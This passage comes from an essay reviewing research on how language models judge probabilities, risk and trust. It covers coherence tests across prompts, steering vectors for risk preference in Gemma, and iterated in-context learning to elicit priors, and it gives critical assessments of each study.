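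However, GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and this kind of context affects how coherent a model's answers are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue but frequently break basic rules of probability across separate conversations. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured this difference by asking models for related probabilities either in one request or in separate ones. One item described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to drive a lorry for a living, to belong to a birdwatching club, and to do both. Separate requests raised the probability of the conjunction, relative to that of its less likely part, by 2.3 to 3.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four effects were below the 5 points that Jhang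 had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They are compatible with a separate adjustment for each question, as in the Bayesian Sampler, but they could also arise because a model that sees related questions together can check that its answers agree.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, kept every question separate and tested seven recent models. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. It gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the gazette is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The later answers imply a value for the first. With the correct figures, this is

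0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The direct and implied answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see which inconsistencies persisted and which changed with the phrasing. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial persistent inconsistencies, and GPT-6.1 Sol had small ones. Longer reasoning did not help, since the two most coherent models wrote the least.

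In some models the direct answers tended to be higher than the implied ones, in others lower, and most of the inconsistency varied from item to item. Potash takes this as a sign that the failures come from each model's training rather than a shared heuristic, which would count against Zhu and Griffiths. That inference is hasty, because when there are two possibilities, such as careful and careless, the Bayesian Sampler also predicts gaps in either direction, depending on the item. The gaps it predicts are also tiny. For the textile plant, ten samples and a flat prior give a direct answer of 33.9% and an implied one of 33.0%.

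Potash's items about a faulty pump are more revealing because they have three possible causes. If the causes are equally likely and the pump has a 50% chance of failing, the same assumptions give an implied answer of about 54%, a gap of 0.17 on the log-odds scale that Potash uses. When the evidence was in words, six of the seven models had average gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 on such items, and the gaps almost vanished when the items stated every number. If these models pull their answers toward 50%, they seem to do so less than a person with ten samples would.

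In Jhang's main experiment, models gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang then averaged. Asking for five did not reliably improve the answers. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, and the only effect clearly larger than the threshold was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, requesting five estimates instead of one put the answer almost 11 points further below 100%. The five estimates resemble the independent samples of the Bayesian Sampler but are not independent, because a model writes them in one reply, where each can influence the next. The result therefore does not affect Zhu and Griffiths's explanation. The results from GPT-5 and Potash's models do narrow the explanation's scope, since it was built for answers that a model gives in a single step.

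### Correcting the answers

Zhu and Griffiths also suggested using incoherence to adjust a model's probabilities without knowing the true ones. They cite a proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Suppose a model puts rain at 0.9 and no rain at 0.3. The nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2, which has a smaller squared error whatever the true probability of rain. Other ways of making the pair coherent can increase the error. Dividing both numbers by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25, which is worse than the original pair if rain is certain.

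Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried both simple division and a more ambitious correction. They used questions about dice, which have known answers, and looked for better probabilities in the model's internal activations. Their method compresses the activations for each question into ten numbers. It then learns to turn an event into its opposite (such as rolling a five into rolling anything else) by flipping the sign of one of those numbers. They read that number as the event's log-odds, because flipping the sign of log-odds turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. They did not give the method the correct probabilities.

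On 480 new events, Gemma-2-9b's written probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 1 by an average of 0.137. For the recovered probabilities, the average difference was 0.038. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.101, against 0.093 for the written answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Division reduced incoherence to 0.002 but didn't improve accuracy either. Because the method's training builds in the link between opposites, the gain in coherence is weak evidence that the model already had better probabilities internally. Zhu and colleagues improved both coherence and accuracy more simply, by showing the model both events together and letting it reason before answering.

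Incoherence may be more useful as a warning. In all seven models that Potash tested, direct answers that disagreed sharply with the implied ones had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of coherent answers. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The disagreement also doesn't show which answer to trust. In these cases, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

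Another reason for caution about forcing models to be coherent comes from *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, in which Chen, Jörke and colleagues at Apple measured how far LLMs depart from Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs. Some ways of having a model take in evidence led to nearly Bayesian revisions, while others led it to follow a learned rule of thumb. So whether an LLM looks Bayesian, as Zhu and Griffiths's explanation assumes, depends partly on how it takes in evidence. The rules of thumb often did better on the task itself, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models' mistaken assumptions about the world. Making a model with such assumptions apply Bayes' rule more faithfully could make its answers worse.

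## Measuring and changing what language models assume about risk, trust and choice

Psychologists often infer what people assume about the world from a long series of small decisions, rather than asking them directly. Zhu has adapted two methods of this kind to LLMs. In one, a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and the options it keeps gradually reveal its preferences. In the other, each answer is used as evidence in the next question, until the answers reveal the model's prior.

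### Three thousand choices between gambles

The Warwick group treated MCMC as a theory of human thought, but it can also measure preferences if a person or a model decides whether to accept each proposed move. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) had GPT-4 choose which of two colours better matched an object such as a strawberry. For four of the six objects, the results were closer to people's overall range of colours than those of three other methods.

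*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model whose activations outsiders can inspect and change. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. Gemma first chose between two gambles. Each later choice was between the gamble it had just chosen and a new random one, with no record of its earlier choices. It made 3,000 choices in all.

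If π(z) is the strength of the model's preference for a gamble z, the method assumes that the model accepts a new gamble z′ in place of z with this probability:

P(accept z′) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Suppose there were only two gambles and Gemma's preference for one was three times as strong as for the other. It would choose that one 75% of the time, and so would hold it in 75% of the rounds. With many gambles, the share of rounds in which it holds each one is also proportional to its preference, so a plot of the kept gambles shows its preferences. This only works if the choices involve some chance. A model that always picked the gamble it preferred would stick with the best one it had seen, and the plot would shrink to almost a single point.

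The researchers then linked the map to the model's activations. They offered Gemma each gamble, asked for one word on how much it appealed, and recorded the activations. A regression estimated how much each activation contributed to predicting a gamble's height on the map. The resulting weights form a *steering vector* v, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations h while the model is working:

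new activations = h + c × v

A positive c should make Gemma seek risk and a negative c should make it avoid risk. But the map shows Gemma's preference for each gamble, which depends on the average payoff as well as the risk. For example, a certain $100 is the best option for both cautious and reckless players. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the vector changes Gemma's attitude to risk.

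For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built two other vectors. For the first, they asked Gemma how much it would pay to play each gamble, a measure economists call the *certainty equivalent*, and ran the same regression on the prices. For the second, they subtracted the average activations for safety words, such as "shelter", from those for risk words, such as "danger".

They first tried the vectors on four choices that psychologists use to study attitudes to risk. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. The other two involved losses of the same sizes. The word vector had little effect. Adding either of the vectors derived from Gemma's own answers made the model more likely to choose the gamble, and subtracting either made it more likely to choose the certain amount.

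Gemma also rated 150 real-world risks from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own. The MCMC vector changed these ratings the most, both when the researchers added the vectors and when they subtracted them, though its lead over the certainty-equivalent vector was much less clear with addition. The vector derived from words changed the ratings more than the certainty-equivalent vector when subtracted, and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B it did so in both directions. The MCMC vector came first in every case, so the ratings favour that method in particular and don't quite support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that vectors derived from behaviour consistently beat the one derived from words.

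A network processes text in successive layers, and the researchers chose the best layer for each vector using the same questions on which they reported results, which probably exaggerates the effects. For the MCMC vector, the best layer was the 39th for gambles and the 8th for ratings. None of the vectors changed Gemma-2-2B's choices between gambles. Zhu and colleagues point out that this model already chose the risky option every time. That explains why the vectors couldn't make it choose the risky option more often, but not why they also failed to make it choose that option less often.

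The MCMC vector also changed what Gemma-2-9B wrote. When the model completed a sentence about stealing a cable TV connection, it described the theft as "not ethical" with the vector subtracted and as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts with the vector added. Zhu and colleagues count such changes as a success because the vector came from gambles and still worked on a very different task. But a developer who only wanted bolder investment advice would see more lenient answers about theft as an unwelcome side effect.

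### A direction that failed to steer

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, had less success with a different risk-related direction. They studied the *realisation effect*, in which people take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and fewer once the loss is settled. They took the average activations of another model, Gemma 3 4B, for prompts about settled outcomes and subtracted the average for open ones. The resulting direction distinguished the two in 91% of matched pairs not used to build it. But adding it while the model chose how much to bet made almost no difference. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the direction.

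Walsh and Barkett did not set out to replicate the steering study. They used a different model, and their direction represented whether an earlier outcome was settled rather than a liking for gambles. They derived it by contrasting prompts, much as Zhu and colleagues derived their unsuccessful word vector. They changed the activations at one layer and only at the last position in the text, whereas Zhu and colleagues tried every layer and changed every position. In a rough check, Walsh and Barkett's direction barely altered whether the model labelled an outcome as settled, so the intervention may have been too weak. They limit their conclusion to this set-up.

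Their result still matters for the steering study because information can be easy to find in a model's activations without having much influence on its decisions. A regression that links activations to preferences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those activations to choose, so the case for the MCMC vector depends on what happened when the researchers added it.

### Feeding a model its own answers

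In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted Princeton's iterated learning to LLMs. Their method, *iterated in-context learning*, uses the same LLM for every learner in the chain. For example, they told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again in a fresh prompt. Each new age carries only a little information about the previous answer, so the starting age gradually loses its influence and the answers come to reflect GPT-4's prior.

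They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. GPT-4's most common answers for lifespans, film takings and cake baking times matched those from earlier experiments with people. They also used the method for events that nobody can look up, and got a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. That date is better read as a summary of what people had written by the time GPT-4 was trained than as a forecast.

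*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, the 2026 paper from Zhu's Hong Kong lab, applies the method to the Trust Game. Two players start with $10 each. The first sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to give back. If the second player receives $15 and returns $6, the return ratio is 0.4.

In each round, Yan, Zhu and Zhu showed a model five past exchanges in which the first player had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. These amounts were tripled, so the second players had received $75 in total. The model predicted what fraction a second player would return next time, and the researchers used its answer to simulate five new exchanges. They ran 270 chains of 30 rounds on each of 20 models, starting 30 chains from each of nine return ratios between 0.1 and 0.9.

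Suppose that a model's prior is Beta(2, 3). Its average is 0.4, and it acts like two imaginary dollars returned and three kept. If the second players returned 45 of their 75 dollars, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is Beta(47, 33), and its average is

(2 + 45) / (5 + 75) = 47/80 = 0.59

If the model answers with a random draw from this distribution, its answers eventually follow the prior. If it always reports the distribution's average, its answers will still average 0.4 in the long run, but in this example their standard deviation would be about 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the prior. Yan, Zhu and Zhu set the temperature to 1 so that the models would sample their answers, yet they describe each answer as the posterior mean and prompt the models for a prediction. The priors they report may therefore be centred correctly but too narrow.

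### A false prior

A learner with no prior can mislead the method more seriously. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, considered a learner who sees ten coin flips and reports the proportion of heads. If seven are heads, the learner answers 0.7, and the researcher simulates ten more flips with that probability of heads. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and the answer never changes again. The chains therefore end at 0 or 1, as though the learner believed that every coin was completely biased. Zhu and Griffiths had found much the same U-shaped distribution in GPT-4's answers about coins and interpreted it as a prior like people's.

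Changing the starting point reveals such a learner. Its chains end at all heads 70% of the time when they begin with seven heads out of ten, and 30% of the time when they begin with three. With a true prior, the result would not depend on the start. Cui and Yu found this dependence in GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and it was not U-shaped. On the lifespan question, all the models they tested passed the test. They did not test GPT-4 itself, so its prior about coins remains in doubt.

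The Trust Game chains appear to pass this test, since they started from nine different ratios and usually settled within 20 rounds. But the starting point also stops mattering when the learner reports averages, so passing does not show that the spread is right.

### How much people give back

In earlier experiments, people returned an average of 0.372 of what they received. Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one. The distributions for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast implied less generosity than people show, while those for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks. This ranking depends on the shape of each distribution as well as its average, so an error in the spread could change it. The human figures come from a meta-analysis, and their narrow spread (a standard deviation of 0.114) probably reflects differences between experiments, which are smaller than differences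 between individuals. If so, a model distribution that accurately described individuals would look too wide.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu also checked whether GPT-4.1's elicited prior could predict how much the model would return after seeing one earlier exchange. The typical error was 0.119 with the elicited prior, 0.127 with the human prior and 0.161 with a flat one. The elicited prior is therefore informative about the model's behaviour, though the human prior predicts it almost as well.

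They then described the first player to GPT-4.1 in different ways. Its average ratio was 0.184 for someone neither warm nor competent, 0.201 for someone competent but cold, 0.345 for someone warm but incompetent, and 0.448 for someone both warm and competent. These four averages predicted most of the variation in its ratios for other descriptions, which included doctors and public figures such as Malala Yousafzai and Mark Zuckerberg. Yan, Zhu and Zhu suggest that GPT-4.1 could stand in for people in such studies. Showing this would require a comparison with real players, because GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratios and the ratings of warmth and competence.

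### Three studies of human choice

At Princeton, Zhu also studied how people make decisions. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model on a million calculations of the kind needed to work out a gamble's average payoff. A regression on the model's activations explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices across a large set of gambling problems, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, a leading psychological account. The model also predicted choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. With a model trained on corrupted answers, the regression still explained 61.4% of the variation in the gambling choices, so correct arithmetic accounts for only part of the success.

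For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games. They scored theories on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the decisions. The Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching alone, scored 24%. A model of limited and error-prone reasoning scored 82%, and 97% when its settings could vary with the game. People seem to reason less reliably in more complex games, especially when working out their own best move.

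Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three possible catastrophes so as to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. Because the chances multiply, a small increase in the lowest can matter more than a large increase in a higher one. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chances of survival. Emphasising survival or showing how much the money would multiply each chance did not help. Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should instead compare complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the overall risk.

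### Zhu on trust and alignment

Zhu's views on AI risk are known from his co-authored papers. In the Trust Game paper, he and his co-authors argue that people should rely on an AI system only as far as its performance warrants, which they call calibrated trust. LLMs can be fluent and persuasive when they are wrong, so maximising trust would encourage people to rely on them too much, while too little trust would waste their help. The experiments are only indirectly relevant to this argument, because the chains measure how much a model expects one player to return to another, and a model could predict that well and still invent references in a literature review.

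In the steering paper, Zhu and his co-authors present steering as one way to align LLMs with people in risky domains such as finance and healthcare. It requires no retraining, and they call it *self-alignment* because the vector comes from the model's own choices and activations. The term is too strong, since somebody still has to decide how cautious the model should be. The experiments made Gemma more or less willing to take risks, but did not try to match its preferences to those of any group of people. Steering also requires access to a model's internal workings, which most developers of leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

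Zhu and Griffiths also warn that if researchers use LLMs to propose and test hypotheses, the models' hidden priors will shape the results and may spread through the literature. The arithmetic paper argues that developers should disclose their training data, because otherwise scientists cannot tell whether a model behaves like a person for an interesting reason or because the data included the experiment.
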